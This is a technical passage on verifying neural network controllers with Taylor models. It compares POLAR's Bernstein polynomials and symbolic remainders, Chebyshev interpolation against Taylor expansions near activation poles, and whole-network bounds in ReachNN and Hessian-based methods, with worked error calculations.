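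It might seem enough to compare the two error bounds and take the polynomial with the smaller one. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with two enclosures of the sigmoid:

0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³ + [−0.000079, 0.000192],

0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³ ± 0.000242.

The first polynomial is the Taylor cubic at 0. The second is the cubic Bernstein polynomial on [−0.3, 0.3], and its error interval is nearly twice as wide. The neuron's pre-activation x is the Taylor model 0.1y − 0.1y² ± 0.1 for y in [−1, 1].

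Wang and colleagues report a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] after composition with the first polynomial and ±0.0253 with the second. The first figure appears to be wrong. The inherited error of ±0.1 contributes 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.025 through the linear term and at most 0.0004 through the cubic term, and truncation at order 3 adds at most 0.00015. With the polynomial's own error, the remainder is about [−0.0255, 0.0257], compared with ±0.0252 for the second polynomial by the same calculation. The second polynomial, though less accurate, still gives a smaller remainder, but the difference is about 2% rather than the reported factor of almost two.

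The Bernstein polynomial gives the smaller total error here because the inherited error is hundreds of times larger than either approximation error, and each polynomial multiplies the inherited error by its own slope. The Taylor polynomial has the sigmoid's slope at 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. The Bernstein polynomial's slope is an average over the range, so it is a little lower.

On wide ranges the difference in slope matters much more. For tanh on [−2, 2], the Taylor cubic has slope 1 − z². If a program bounds the two terms separately, it multiplies a small inherited remainder by up to 1 + 4 = 5. With the Bernstein cubic, about 0.580z − 0.0245z³, the same procedure multiplies it by at most 0.87.

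POLAR-Express therefore composes both polynomials with the incoming Taylor model and keeps the result with the smaller remainder. The second composition adds little computation. In the six-input network from the term count, it takes about a sixth as many multiplications as the weighted sum before it. But POLAR-Express chooses separately for each neuron, which doesn't guarantee the tightest bound at the output, because a later layer might have cancelled part of a rejected polynomial.

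### Carrying matrices instead of boxes

Choosing a better polynomial reduces the new error at each neuron, but old errors still pass through every later layer. POLAR handles these with symbolic remainders. A symbolic remainder is an interval that the program stores together with the matrices that act on it and evaluates only when it needs a number. Huang and colleagues adapted the technique from *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016), which dealt with differential equations.

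Let the network's input be a Taylor model with the remainder I₁, and let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i. The linear coefficients of the layer's activation polynomials form a diagonal matrix Qᵢ, because each activation depends only on its own neuron. The output of the first layer is then

q₁(x) + J₁ + Q₁W₁I₁,

where q₁ is the new polynomial and J₁ contains the errors that arise in this layer. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic would now compute a box around Q₁W₁I₁. POLAR stores I₁ and the matrix Q₁W₁ instead. The second layer multiplies the linear parts by Q₂W₂, which gives

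q₂(x) + J₂ + Q₂W₂J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I₁.

The program multiplies the four matrices in the last term before applying the product to the interval. At each further layer, it multiplies every stored matrix by that layer's QᵢWᵢ and adds one new interval to the list.

Take two layers of two tanh neurons, and suppose both entries of I₁ are ±0.01. The weights and slopes are

W₁ with rows (0.5, 1) and (1, −1.2), slopes 0.8 and 0.5,

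W₂ with rows (1, 1) and (0.8, −1), slopes 0.6 and 0.5.

Multiplying each row by its slope gives

Q₁W₁ with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.6),

Q₂W₂ with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.5).

If the program computes a box at each layer, the first layer turns ±0.01 into (0.4 + 0.8) · 0.01 = ±0.012 and (0.5 + 0.6) · 0.01 = ±0.011, and the second layer turns those into ±0.0138 and ±0.0103. If the program multiplies the matrices first, the product has rows (0.54, 0.12) and (−0.09, 0.62), and the final ranges are ±0.0066 and ±0.0071.

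The improvement comes from cancellation between terms of opposite sign. The second input error reaches the first output neuron by two paths, with factors 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.6 · (−0.6) = −0.36, so most of its effect cancels. A box after the first layer loses the fact that both paths carry the same error. If all the weights were positive, nothing would cancel and the two methods would agree. They also agree on an error that has passed through only one matrix, so the bound on J₁'s effect is no tighter in the second layer and starts to improve in the third.

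Wide layers allow more cancellation. Suppose 64 neurons lie between two weight matrices whose entries all have the same size but random signs. For each pair of an incoming error and an outgoing neuron, the method with boxes adds the sizes of 64 equally large contributions. Multiplying the matrices first would keep the signs, so the sum would on average be only about 6.4 times as large as one contribution, and the remainder would be about ten times smaller. Trained weights don't have random signs, so this is only a rough guide to the gain in a real network.

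### The terms that still need a box

Only the linear part of an activation polynomial can become a matrix. In the second-order expansion used for Verisig 2.0, the inherited error e appears in three terms: σ′(m)e, σ″(m)(p − m)e and ½σ″(m)e². The first stays symbolic, with σ′(m) as an entry of Qᵢ. The program has to enclose the other two immediately in an interval Jᵢ, along with the truncated terms and the activation's own error. From the next layer on, Jᵢ is also a symbolic remainder, so each interval loses its connection to earlier errors only once, not at every layer.

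Nearly all of the inherited error stays in the linear term when the range is narrow, but much of it goes into a box when the range is wide. In the earlier example of tanh near 0.66, more than a third of it goes into a box on a range of half-width 0.5.

To bound the nonlinear terms, the program also needs a range for the old error in the pre-activation. Wang and colleagues' published formula encloses Q₁W₁I₁ in a box before multiplying by W₂. In the example above, this gives a valid range of ±0.023 for the first neuron of the second layer, but computing W₂Q₁W₁ first gives a tighter range of ±0.011.

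### Symbolic remainders and QR preconditioning

QR preconditioning addresses the same problem by fitting a new box around the errors in rotated coordinates at every step, so the program stores only one rotation matrix however long the computation runs. A symbolic remainder needs no new box for the linear part, but the program must store another matrix and interval for each layer. On Neumaier's matrix, the two methods give almost the same growth over ten steps.

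Verisig 2.0 has to rotate the remainder back at every layer, which nearly doubled the first neuron's inherited remainder in the preconditioning example. A symbolic remainder avoids this widening because the slopes only scale the rows of the weight matrix. Symbolic remainders also work when layers differ in size.

At layer i, the program updates i − 1 stored matrices, so the total time grows with the square of the number of layers, rather than linearly as in the basic procedure. The extra computation hardly matters for the controllers in these studies, which have two or three hidden layers. With 64 neurons per layer, the largest matrix product takes about 262,000 multiplications, fewer than the 344,000 needed for one layer's weighted sums of cubic polynomials in six variables.

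At the end of the network, POLAR replaces the whole list with one interval, so the symbolic form covers only a single pass through the controller. The next control step starts with an ordinary remainder.

### What each idea contributes

Huang and colleagues test the two ideas separately on a small network. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output neuron, all with sigmoid activations. The Taylor models have order 2, and the ones used as inputs have ranges about three units wide.

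| Method | Remainder |
|---|---|
| Taylor polynomials | about 10²³ in the first hidden layer |
| Bernstein polynomials | ±0.132 at the output |
| Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders | ±0.069 at the output |

The first row exaggerates the weakness of Taylor polynomials. For a sigmoid expanded to order 2, Lagrange's formula bounds the error by r³/48, where r is the half-width of the pre-activation range. Even if every weight were 3, the largest in the network, this bound would be below 20. A remainder of 10²³ must come from a much cruder error bound. An error of 20 is also useless for a function with values between 0 and 1, so the conclusion that Bernstein polynomials work better on such wide ranges still holds.

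Symbolic remainders cut the remainder by 48%, a fairly large gain for layers of only two neurons. The final model still keeps little of the dependence on the inputs in this example. Its polynomial varies by at most about ±0.012 over the whole input set, so the remainder interval accounts for roughly 85% of the output bound.

The larger experiments compare complete tools, so they measure the combined effect of the ideas. In the ICLR version, Huang and colleagues used six benchmark systems with four controllers each, and the same orders and step sizes for all tools. POLAR settled 23 of the 24 cases. On the 12 controllers with only sigmoid or tanh activations, POLAR and Verisig 2.0 each settled 11, and POLAR was between 1.7 and 14 times faster where both succeeded. The paper's largest reported speedup, 353 times faster than the next-best tool, comes from a network that mixes ReLU and tanh, which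 Verisig 2.0 can't handle.

The table gives running times in seconds for some of the smooth controllers. The last column contains single-threaded times from the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, measured on a different computer.

| System | Network | POLAR, ICLR version | Verisig 2.0, same study | POLAR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 20 | 47 | 1.1 |
| B2 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | unknown | 7 | 0.75 |
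| B2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 3 | unknown | 3.2 |
| B5 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 16 | 179 | 3.8 |
| B6 | tanh, 3 × 20 | 6 | 70 | 0.75 |
| Attitude control | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 201 | crashed | 10.6 |

POLAR's advantage over Verisig 2.0 is largest on networks with three hidden layers. This fits the theory that symbolic remainders help more with every added layer, but the tools also differ in their polynomials and code. On the small systems, Wang and colleagues found that POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 produce nearly the same reachable sets, so POLAR-Express's advantage there is mainly speed. On the attitude control system, the tools also differ in precision. In the ICLR study, POLAR followed the system's six state variables for 30 control steps from an initial set 0.01 wide in each variable, while Verisig 2.0's remainder grew so fast that the tool crashed after a few steps.

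Huang and colleagues attribute the one failure in the ICLR version, the sigmoid controller of B2, mainly to truncation. Dropping the highest terms of a Taylor polynomial leaves the Taylor polynomial of lower order, but dropping them from a Bernstein polynomial leaves a less accurate approximation than the lower-order Bernstein polynomial. For tanh on [−2, 2], removing the cubic term from the order-3 Bernstein polynomial, 0.580z − 0.0245z³, raises the error bound from 0.21 to 0.41. The order-1 Bernstein polynomial, a line with the lower slope 0.482, has an error of 0.28.

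By 2023, the tool could also use Taylor polynomials, and it proved this case in under a second. The choice between the two polynomials may be the reason. But Huang and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to the order and the step size, and those settings may also have changed between the two papers.

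## Wide input sets: Taylor against Chebyshev expansions

Raising the order of a Taylor polynomial makes it more accurate only if the pre-activation range is narrow enough. The table gives the largest error of the Taylor polynomial of tanh expanded around 0.

| Pre-activation range | Order 3 | Order 9 | Order 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.095 | 0.0063 | 0.000002 |
| ±1.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| ±2 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 540 |

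On ±1.5 a higher order barely helps, and on ±2 it does harm, although tanh is smooth everywhere and never leaves [−1, 1].

### Poles close to the real line

The reason is that tanh has poles, which are points in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. Its denominator, eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ, is zero at z = ±iπ/2 and at odd multiples of these points. A Taylor series converges inside the largest disc around its expansion point that contains no pole, and diverges outside it. The series of tanh at 0 therefore converges only for |z| < π/2, or about 1.57. The sigmoid has its nearest poles at ±iπ, so its series at 0 converges for |z| < π, or about 3.14.

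For an expansion at the midpoint m, the radius of convergence is the distance from m to the nearest pole:

√(m² + π²) for the sigmoid, and √(m² + π²/4) for tanh.

The radius of convergence is smallest when the midpoint m is 0, where the neuron switches between its two extremes, and grows as m moves away from 0 in either direction. On a range with half-width 2, the tanh series diverges at the ends if m is within 1.24 of 0.

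Large weights can turn a small input box into a range this wide. Four inputs known to within ±0.1, each with weight 5, give ±2. In later layers, each input is the output of another tanh neuron and can vary by up to ±1. A neuron with 20 such inputs and weights of average absolute value 0.3 can have a pre-activation range of ±6, almost four times the radius of convergence at 0.

### A disc and an ellipse

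Xie and Alanwar, in a preprint, turn this observation into a theorem about how wide a range a polynomial can cover. Let w be the half-width of the range, d the distance from its midpoint to the nearest pole, and ε the largest error one will accept. The theorem assumes that the nearest poles are a single conjugate pair off the real line, as they are for the sigmoid and tanh. For large enough N, the Taylor polynomial of degree N then has an error of at least

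(c/N) · (w/d)ᴺ⁺¹,

where c is positive and does not depend on N. If w is greater than d, this grows without limit as N increases. The pole distance d is therefore a cap on the half-width, and a higher degree can approach the cap but not lift it.

The power of w/d comes from the part of the function that one pole ζ contributes, A/(x − ζ). Its Taylor series at m is a geometric series with ratio u = (x − m)/(ζ − m), so the terms up to degree N leave a remainder proportional to uᴺ⁺¹/(1 − u). At the ends of the range, |u| = w/d. The conjugate pole contributes a mirror-image term, and the two terms can cancel at individual points. Xie and Alanwar show that they can't cancel at every point of a short interval near the end of the range, but their argument weakens the bound by the factor 1/N. The remaining poles are farther away, so their contributions grow more slowly and can't offset the first two.

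The theorem allows exceptions at low degree, where a Taylor polynomial might meet a loose tolerance beyond the cap. These exceptions are of little use for the sigmoid at midpoint 0. At half-width π, the Taylor polynomial's error exceeds 1/π ≈ 0.318 at every degree, and it increases on wider ranges. By comparison, the constant 1/2 with a remainder of ±0.5 encloses the sigmoid everywhere.

A Chebyshev interpolant avoids the cap. It is the polynomial of degree N that agrees with the function at the N + 1 points

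m + w · cos((i + ½)π/(N + 1)), for i = 0, …, N,

which spread over the whole range and crowd together near its ends. The second half of the proof substitutes x = m + (w/2)(v + 1/v). This maps the unit circle |v| = 1 onto the range and each larger circle |v| = ρ onto an ellipse around it, with foci at the ends of the range. The Chebyshev polynomials, which serve as the basis here, become (vᵏ + v⁻ᵏ)/2. A Chebyshev series is therefore a series in powers of v and 1/v, and it converges as long as some ellipse around the range contains no pole. If the function has no pole inside the ellipse for ρ and stays below M in absolute value there, the interpolant's error is at most

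4M / ((ρ − 1)ρᴺ).

A pole at height d directly above the midpoint lies on the ellipse with

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

ρ is above 1 for every w, because an ellipse can cover a wide range and still be thin enough to exclude the poles. A disc covering the same range would extend far enough from the real line to include them. As the range widens, ρ approaches 1 and convergence slows. The logarithm of ρ is then close to d/w, so the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. For an error of 10⁻⁶ on the sigmoid, the rate ρ⁻ᴺ gives an estimated degree of about 19 for half-width 4, 45 for half-width 10 and 88 for half-width 20.

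Xie and Alanwar also measured the largest half-width for which their bounds guarantee an error of at most 10⁻⁶. With Taylor polynomials of the sigmoid at 0, it was 0.22 at degree 4, 1.42 at degree 16 and 2.4 at degree 48, always below π. With Chebyshev interpolants, it was about 2.7 at degree 16, passed π near degree 20, and reached 5.1 at degree 32. It then rose only to 5.7 at degree 48, although the convergence rate alone would allow more than 10, probably because the error bounds were looser than the interpolant's actual error.

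### The sigmoid on [−4, 4]

For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the half-width of 4 exceeds the pole distance of 3.14. The Taylor coefficients shrink from 0.25 for x to 0.0000214 for x⁹, but at x = 4 the powers of x grow faster than the coefficients shrink, and the odd terms from x to x⁹ have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60. At degree 10 the largest error is 3.46, more than three times the sigmoid's whole range on this interval.

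The coefficients of the Chebyshev interpolant over the same degrees have absolute values 0.559, 0.094, 0.022, 0.0050 and 0.0011. Chebyshev polynomials never exceed 1 in absolute value on the range, so these are also the largest absolute values of the terms. Here ρ is 2.06, so each coefficient should be about 0.236 times the previous one. The ratio of the last two is 0.224. The largest error at degree 10 is 0.00044.

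| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.035 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The Taylor error at degree 16 follows from the series, and the other values are from Xie and Alanwar. The last Chebyshev entry is at the limit of double precision. Bernstein polynomials, which POLAR tries alongside Taylor polynomials, never diverge, but they improve very slowly. In Xie and Alanwar's results, each doubling of the degree reduces the Bernstein error by less than a factor of 2, so it takes four doublings to gain about one decimal digit, although they report a gain of one digit per doubling.

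Chebyshev interpolants are also more accurate on narrow ranges. For tanh on ±0.25, the cubic interpolant has an error of 0.000016, about an eighth of the Taylor cubic's. On ±2 its error is 0.07, about a third of the Bernstein cubic's. The standard error formula for interpolation explains the advantage on narrow ranges. If a polynomial agrees with f at the points x₀, …, x_N, its error at x is

f⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾(c) · (x − x₀)(x − x₁)…(x − x_N) / (N + 1)!

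for some c in the range. When all the points coincide at the midpoint, the polynomial is the Taylor polynomial and the product can be as large as wᴺ⁺¹. At the Chebyshev points, the product is at most wᴺ⁺¹/2ᴺ. The same bound on the derivative therefore gives an error bound 2ᴺ times smaller, or 16 times at degree 4.

The quality of the error bound matters as much as the choice of polynomial. Brisebarre and Joldeş (2010), in *Chebyshev Interpolation Polynomial-based Tools for Rigorous Computing*, compared the two kinds of model on functions of one variable. One of their test functions is in effect a network with two tanh neurons,

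tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1].

At degree 10, the Taylor model had an error bound of 8.68, and the better of the two Chebyshev models had one of 0.00175. The Taylor series converges over both neurons' input ranges, which have half-width 1, because its radius of convergence at the expansion points, 0.5 and −0.5, is 1.65. The Taylor polynomial's actual error is about 0.003, and a direct bound on the eleventh derivative of tanh would give a remainder of ±0.018 for the two neurons together. The bound of 8.68 must therefore come from a cruder estimate, presumably because the program built tanh out of simpler functions. The Chebyshev bound was also loose, since the actual error was below 10⁻⁶.

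### Closed loops

Xie and Alanwar tested both kinds of polynomial in the same verification program. They used the same set representation, arithmetic, step size and tolerance for both, so any difference in the results comes from the polynomials and their error bounds. The program represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map. A polynomial zonotope is the image of a box under a polynomial map, usually with an added zonotope for errors. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example

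(4 + 2a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁³a₂ + b, 4 + 2a₂ + 2a₁³a₂),

where a₁, a₂ and b range over [−1, 1]. The variables a₁ and a₂ correspond to the inputs of a Taylor model, and b to its remainder.

The experiments measured the largest initial set that the program could follow to the end of a run without its bounds blowing up. Most of the systems have no neural network but contain a nonlinear term of interest. The polynomials had degree 4. The last column gives the largest half-width with Chebyshev interpolants divided by the largest with Taylor polynomials.

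| System | Nonlinear part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tora | tanh network | 1.67 |
| Tora | sigmoid network | 1.34 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with switched damping | sigmoid | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control | tanh network | 1.05 |
| Orbit under gravity | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomials | 1.00 |

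Even a small difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. For the two damped oscillators, the task was to prove that both state variables stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. Both versions proved this from a moderate initial set. From a larger one, which simulations suggest is also safe, the Taylor version's bounds blew up at step 17 for rational damping and step 21 for switched damping, while the Chebyshev version completed both proofs.

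Tora gives the clearest comparison for neural controllers. On the published initial set, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agreed to eight significant digits. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged that set. With the sigmoid controller, both versions followed the true set closely up to about 46 times the published width. At 75.5 times, the Taylor version's final set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev version's, and beyond about 76 times the Taylor version failed. Raising the Taylor degree from 4 to 8 did not help. The Chebyshev version failed only beyond about 102 times the published width.

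The failure builds up over several control steps. At 82 times the published width, the two sets differed by at most 10% up to the fifth step. The ratio then rose to 1.7 at step 7, 2.2 at step 8 and 3.6 at step 9. At step 10, the Taylor version's bounds passed the limit beyond which a run counts as failed. The Chebyshev version finished, but its set was about eight times as wide as the true one.

These initial sets are far larger than the benchmark requires, and the Chebyshev version's advantage also depends on the safety limit. The published task requires each state variable to stay within ±2. For limits up to ±2.5, all the methods verified the same initial sets, because the true trajectories come close to the limit. The Chebyshev version verified wider sets only at limits of ±4 and above. At ±48, its sets were at least 1.30 times as wide with the sigmoid controller and 1.56 times as wide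 with the tanh controller. On the cruise controller and on B1, both versions also proved the property at the published settings.

### Why the gain in closed loops is small

At degree 4 the error grows as the fifth power of the set's width, so a 16-fold smaller error allows a set only 1.74 times wider, the fifth root of 16. This limit applies to ranges well inside the radius of convergence, and to sine, cosine and the exponential on every range, since they have no poles. For these three functions, the width can increase by a factor of at most 2^(N/(N+1)) at degree N, which is always below 2.

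In two other cases, Xie and Alanwar predict practically no gain from Chebyshev expansions. If a system's equations are polynomials, the program has nothing to approximate, and 280 paired runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. If the singularity lies on the real line, as in the equations of gravity, a valid range can never include it, so the singularity is always farther from the midpoint than the half-width and the Taylor series converges. The two versions also tied on a ReLU controller.

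The wrapping effect was the main obstacle in most of the closed loops. The program puts the errors into a box at each step, and on the oscillator with switched damping both versions failed once that box was about one unit wide, although simulated trajectories contracted to a point. From degree 8 on, the two versions failed at the same width. This remained true with a steeper sigmoid, contrary to what Xie and Alanwar had predicted, because the width at which both failed shrank almost as fast as the distance to the pole. They suggest QR preconditioning to reduce the wrapping effect and leave it to future work.

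The size of the advantage also depends on how tightly the program bounds the Taylor error. In their first experiments, Xie and Alanwar used Taylor error bounds for the sigmoid that were 9 to 30 times the actual error, and the Chebyshev version could handle initial sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor version could. They also report results with better derivative bounds for both versions, which reduced the ratios to between 1.09 and 1.22. With these bounds, the Taylor version is a fairly strong baseline. On the pendulum, it handled initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as those handled by TMJets, an existing Taylor model tool. However, TMJets covers motion in continuous time, whereas Xie and Alanwar's results apply to a version of each system that advances in fixed steps, without a bound on the error this introduces.

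Every run that succeeded also passed a check against 200,000 random samples and all the corners of the initial set. The program widens its error bounds to allow for rounding, but the preprint has no complete proof that the allowance is sufficient.

### Changing the polynomial or splitting the set

The theorem concerns which polynomial to use for an activation, so it is not an argument against Taylor models in the broad sense, which allow any polynomial with a valid error interval. It also departs less from existing practice than Xie and Alanwar suggest when they say that nearly all current methods rely on Taylor expansions. POLAR and *ReachNN* use Bernstein polynomials, and Kochdumper and colleagues had already fitted a quadratic over the whole pre-activation range by minimizing the mean squared error at ten evenly spaced samples of the activation. In their experiments, this usually worked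 better than a Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh. For tanh on [−2, 2], the fitted quadratic is off by at most 0.20, while the second-order Taylor polynomial is off by up to 1.04.

Brisebarre and Joldeş discuss an older objection to Chebyshev series, which concerns multiplication. Truncating the product of two Taylor polynomials gives the Taylor polynomial of the product. But the product of two Chebyshev polynomials of degrees i and j is half the sum of those of degrees i + j and |i − j|. High-degree terms contribute to low-degree ones, so truncating both factors first changes the low-degree terms of the result. Brisebarre and Joldeş multiply the truncated series anyway and include the difference in the remainder. Their Taylor models were still two to three times faster where Taylor polynomials were accurate. Xie and Alanwar avoid the problem by using Chebyshev interpolation only for functions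 of one variable, such as an activation, and the rest of their program works as before.

A more accurate polynomial can still give a larger remainder, as with POLAR's two candidates. On [−2, 2] the cubic Chebyshev interpolant of tanh is about 0.909z − 0.116z³. When its slope is bounded term by term, it multiplies an inherited remainder by up to 2.3, compared with 0.87 for the less accurate Bernstein cubic. Xie and Alanwar tested Chebyshev interpolants only with polynomial zonotopes, so whether they would improve a tool with symbolic remainders is still unknown.

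When a range is too wide, the usual remedy is to split the input set. This helps a Taylor polynomial by halving the range and by moving the expansion point away from 0, which increases the radius of convergence. For the sigmoid on [0, 4], the midpoint is 2, the half-width is 2 and the radius of convergence is 3.72. The degree-10 Taylor polynomial has an error of about 0.0007 there, compared with 3.46 on [−4, 4]. One split therefore brings the error close to the Chebyshev interpolant's 0.00044 on the whole range. Splitting is less convenient for a network, because splitting the range of one input rarely halves the range of every neuron.

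Xie and Alanwar measured how many runs splitting requires on the oscillator with rational damping, which has two state variables. Their program cut a set in half along its widest side whenever a run failed. For an initial set just small enough for the Chebyshev version to handle whole, the Taylor version needed two parts, which took three runs including the failed one. For a set about 20% wider, the Taylor version needed three parts and the Chebyshev version two. For one about 40% wider, the Taylor version needed four and the Chebyshev version three. The Taylor version thus took three times as many runs as the Chebyshev version in the first case, but only 1.4 times as many in the last. Splitting could require many more runs in systems with many variables, because if every direction is too wide, each round of cuts multiplies the number of parts by 2ⁿ for n variables.

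## One expansion for the whole network

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR approximate each activation separately and then combine the results layer by layer. Another approach treats the whole network as one function of its inputs and approximates that function directly. The degree of the polynomial then doesn't multiply with every layer, and no layer passes a remainder on to the next. The difficult part is the error bound, which has to hold for the whole network at once. The derivatives of tanh are easy to bound, but a network with thousands of weights has no simple formula for its higher derivatives.

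### A polynomial from samples

*ReachNN* avoids derivatives altogether. It evaluates the network κ on a grid over the input box, with d + 1 equally spaced points per input, and combines the values into a multivariate Bernstein polynomial. For two inputs scaled to [0, 1], this is

P(x, y) = Σ κ(i/d, k/d) · C(d, i)xⁱ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ⁱ · C(d, k)yᵏ(1 − y)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over i and k from 0 to d.

The formula needs only the network's values, so it works for any mixture of activations. In a closed loop, the program fits P on a box around the current reachable set and then substitutes the Taylor model of that set into P. The controller's output therefore remains a function of the system's initial state.

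The error bound is the many-variable form of the one that POLAR later used for single neurons. The program cuts the box into cells, with pⱼ cells along input j, and compares P with κ at the centre of each cell. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the network and wⱼ the width of the box along input j, the bound is

(largest |P − κ| over all centres) + L · √(Σ (wⱼ/pⱼ)²).

*ReachNN* computes the Lipschitz constant L by multiplying one factor per layer. Each factor is the norm of the layer's weight matrix times the steepest slope of the activation on its range.

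The proof assumes that P has the same Lipschitz constant as the network, but the theorem it cites covers only one variable. With several variables, P's constant can be larger. For example, the function √(x² + y²) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is x + y − 0.586xy, which has slope √2 at the origin. With n inputs, P's Lipschitz constant can be up to √n times L, so multiplying the last term of the bound by (1 + √n)/2 fixes the proof. The computed L is usually much larger than the network's true constant, so this error may well not have affected the published results.

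To keep the last term below a chosen precision s, the program needs L·wⱼ·√n/s cells along each input. If L is 5, the box is 0.1 wide in every direction and s is 0.01, each control step needs 71² = 5,041 samples for two inputs, 100 million for four and about 3.5 trillion for six. The number of polynomial coefficients also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With six inputs, a polynomial of degree 3 in each input has 4⁶ = 4,096 coefficients, compared with 84 if its total degree is limited to 3. A separate formula bounds the error without sampling, but in the two-input case it would require degree 1,250 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

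The tests covered six systems with four controllers each, and *ReachNN* proved the property for 16 of the 24. On the 12 controllers with only sigmoid or tanh activations, *ReachNN* and the original Verisig each succeeded on six. Where both succeeded, Verisig took 7 to 27 seconds and *ReachNN* took 244 to 1,481 seconds. On the sigmoid controller of B6, which has four state variables, *ReachNN* ran for nine hours without finding a proof, while Verisig took 34 seconds.

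Much of the trouble came from the error bound rather than the polynomial. For the sigmoid and tanh controllers of B2, sampled errors in a box 0.2 wide were on the order of 0.0001, but the reported bounds were about 0.02. A large Lipschitz constant L loosens the bound further. For a ReLU controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, L was 874.5, and the bounds became useless by the tenth control step. Training a new network to imitate the old one, with a penalty on L, reduced L to 14.7 and made the reachable sets much tighter. With four inputs, this reduction cuts the number of samples needed for a given precision by a factor of about 12 million. However, the resulting guarantee applies to the new network, not the one it imitates.

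ReachNN*, the parallel successor to ReachNN from 2020, sped up the sampling but did not change how the sample count grows. Verisig 2.0 overtook it on most benchmarks. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) reports speedups of up to 2,500 times over ReachNN*, using one processor core while ReachNN* used 32, but its method also changes how the controller is trained. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) reports a 768-fold speedup for its tool DeepNNC, whose advantage is greatest in low dimensions.

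Regression is another way to get a polynomial from samples. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) fits a polynomial to input-output pairs, then computes a rigorous bound on the polynomial's distance from the network. Its tool, Sherlock, handled systems of up to 17 state variables but accepts only ReLU networks. On the six ReLU controllers in *ReachNN*'s tests, both tools completed every proof. Sherlock took 3 to 139 seconds and *ReachNN* took 128 to 7,842.

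### Two objections to Taylor models

*ReachNN* gives two reasons for not using a Taylor expansion of the network: ReLU networks are not differentiable, and no theoretical upper bound on the error was available.

Layerwise tools can now handle ReLUs, because POLAR's Bernstein polynomials need no derivatives. An expansion of the whole network still requires smooth activations.

Lagrange's formula gives an error bound for the Taylor expansion of a single neuron. In 2019 it was fair to object that expansions of whole networks lacked such a bound, but work on derivative bounds has since supplied bounds for expansions of order 1 and 2.

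### A first-order expansion

Sharifi and Fazlyab, in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, expand the whole network around the midpoint m of the input set. Automatic differentiation gives the gradient of the network f at m, and the error depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the norm of the Hessian is at most L₁ everywhere on the set, then

f(m + δ) lies within ½L₁‖δ‖² of f(m) + ∇f(m)·δ,

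where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step δ. This is a Taylor model of order 1 for the whole network. (Sharifi and Fazlyab say that *ReachNN* approximates each neuron separately, but it too works on the whole network.)

To find L₁, they use the fact that the Hessian is a sum with one term per hidden layer. The term for a layer is at most the product of

- the square of the steepest slope from the network's input to the layer's pre-activations,
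- the largest value, over the layer's neurons, of the activation's curvature times the neuron's effect on the output.

The curvature of tanh is at most 4/(3√3), or about 0.770. In a chain of three tanh neurons that each multiply their input by 2, the slopes from the network's input to the three pre-activations are 2, 4 and 8, and the neurons affect the output by factors of up to 4, 2 and 1. The three terms are therefore 12.3, 24.6 and 49.3, which add up to an L₁ of 86.2.

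Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices would give valid slopes, but it ignores cancellation between weights of opposite sign. Sharifi and Fazlyab instead split each activation into a line with half its steepest slope and a remaining part that is at most half as steep as the activation. The program can multiply the matrices for the lines before it takes a norm, so weights can cancel as they do in POLAR's symbolic remainders. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that this "loop transformation" never gives a larger constant than the product of norms. In their small two-layer example, it reduces the constant from 6.22 to 6.09.

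### Adding the second order

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, also use the Hessian at the midpoint m. Their method, HiTaB, needs a constant L₂ such that the Hessian changes by at most L₂r between any two points a distance r apart. Along a straight line from m, the curvature at distance r therefore differs from the curvature at m by at most L₂r. Integrating this difference twice gives an error of at most L₂r³/6.

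Let g be the length of the gradient at m, λ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at m (or 0 if that is negative), and L₀ a Lipschitz constant of the network. On a ball of radius ε around m, the network's output is at most each of the following:

- order 0: f(m) + L₀ε
- order 1: f(m) + gε + ½L₁ε²
- order 2: f(m) + gε + ½λε² + L₂ε³/6

Applying the same formulas to −f gives lower bounds. Comparing the upper bounds in pairs shows where each is tighter:

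- order 1 beats order 0 if ε < 2(L₀ − g)/L₁,
- order 2 beats order 1 if ε < 3(L₁ − λ)/L₂.

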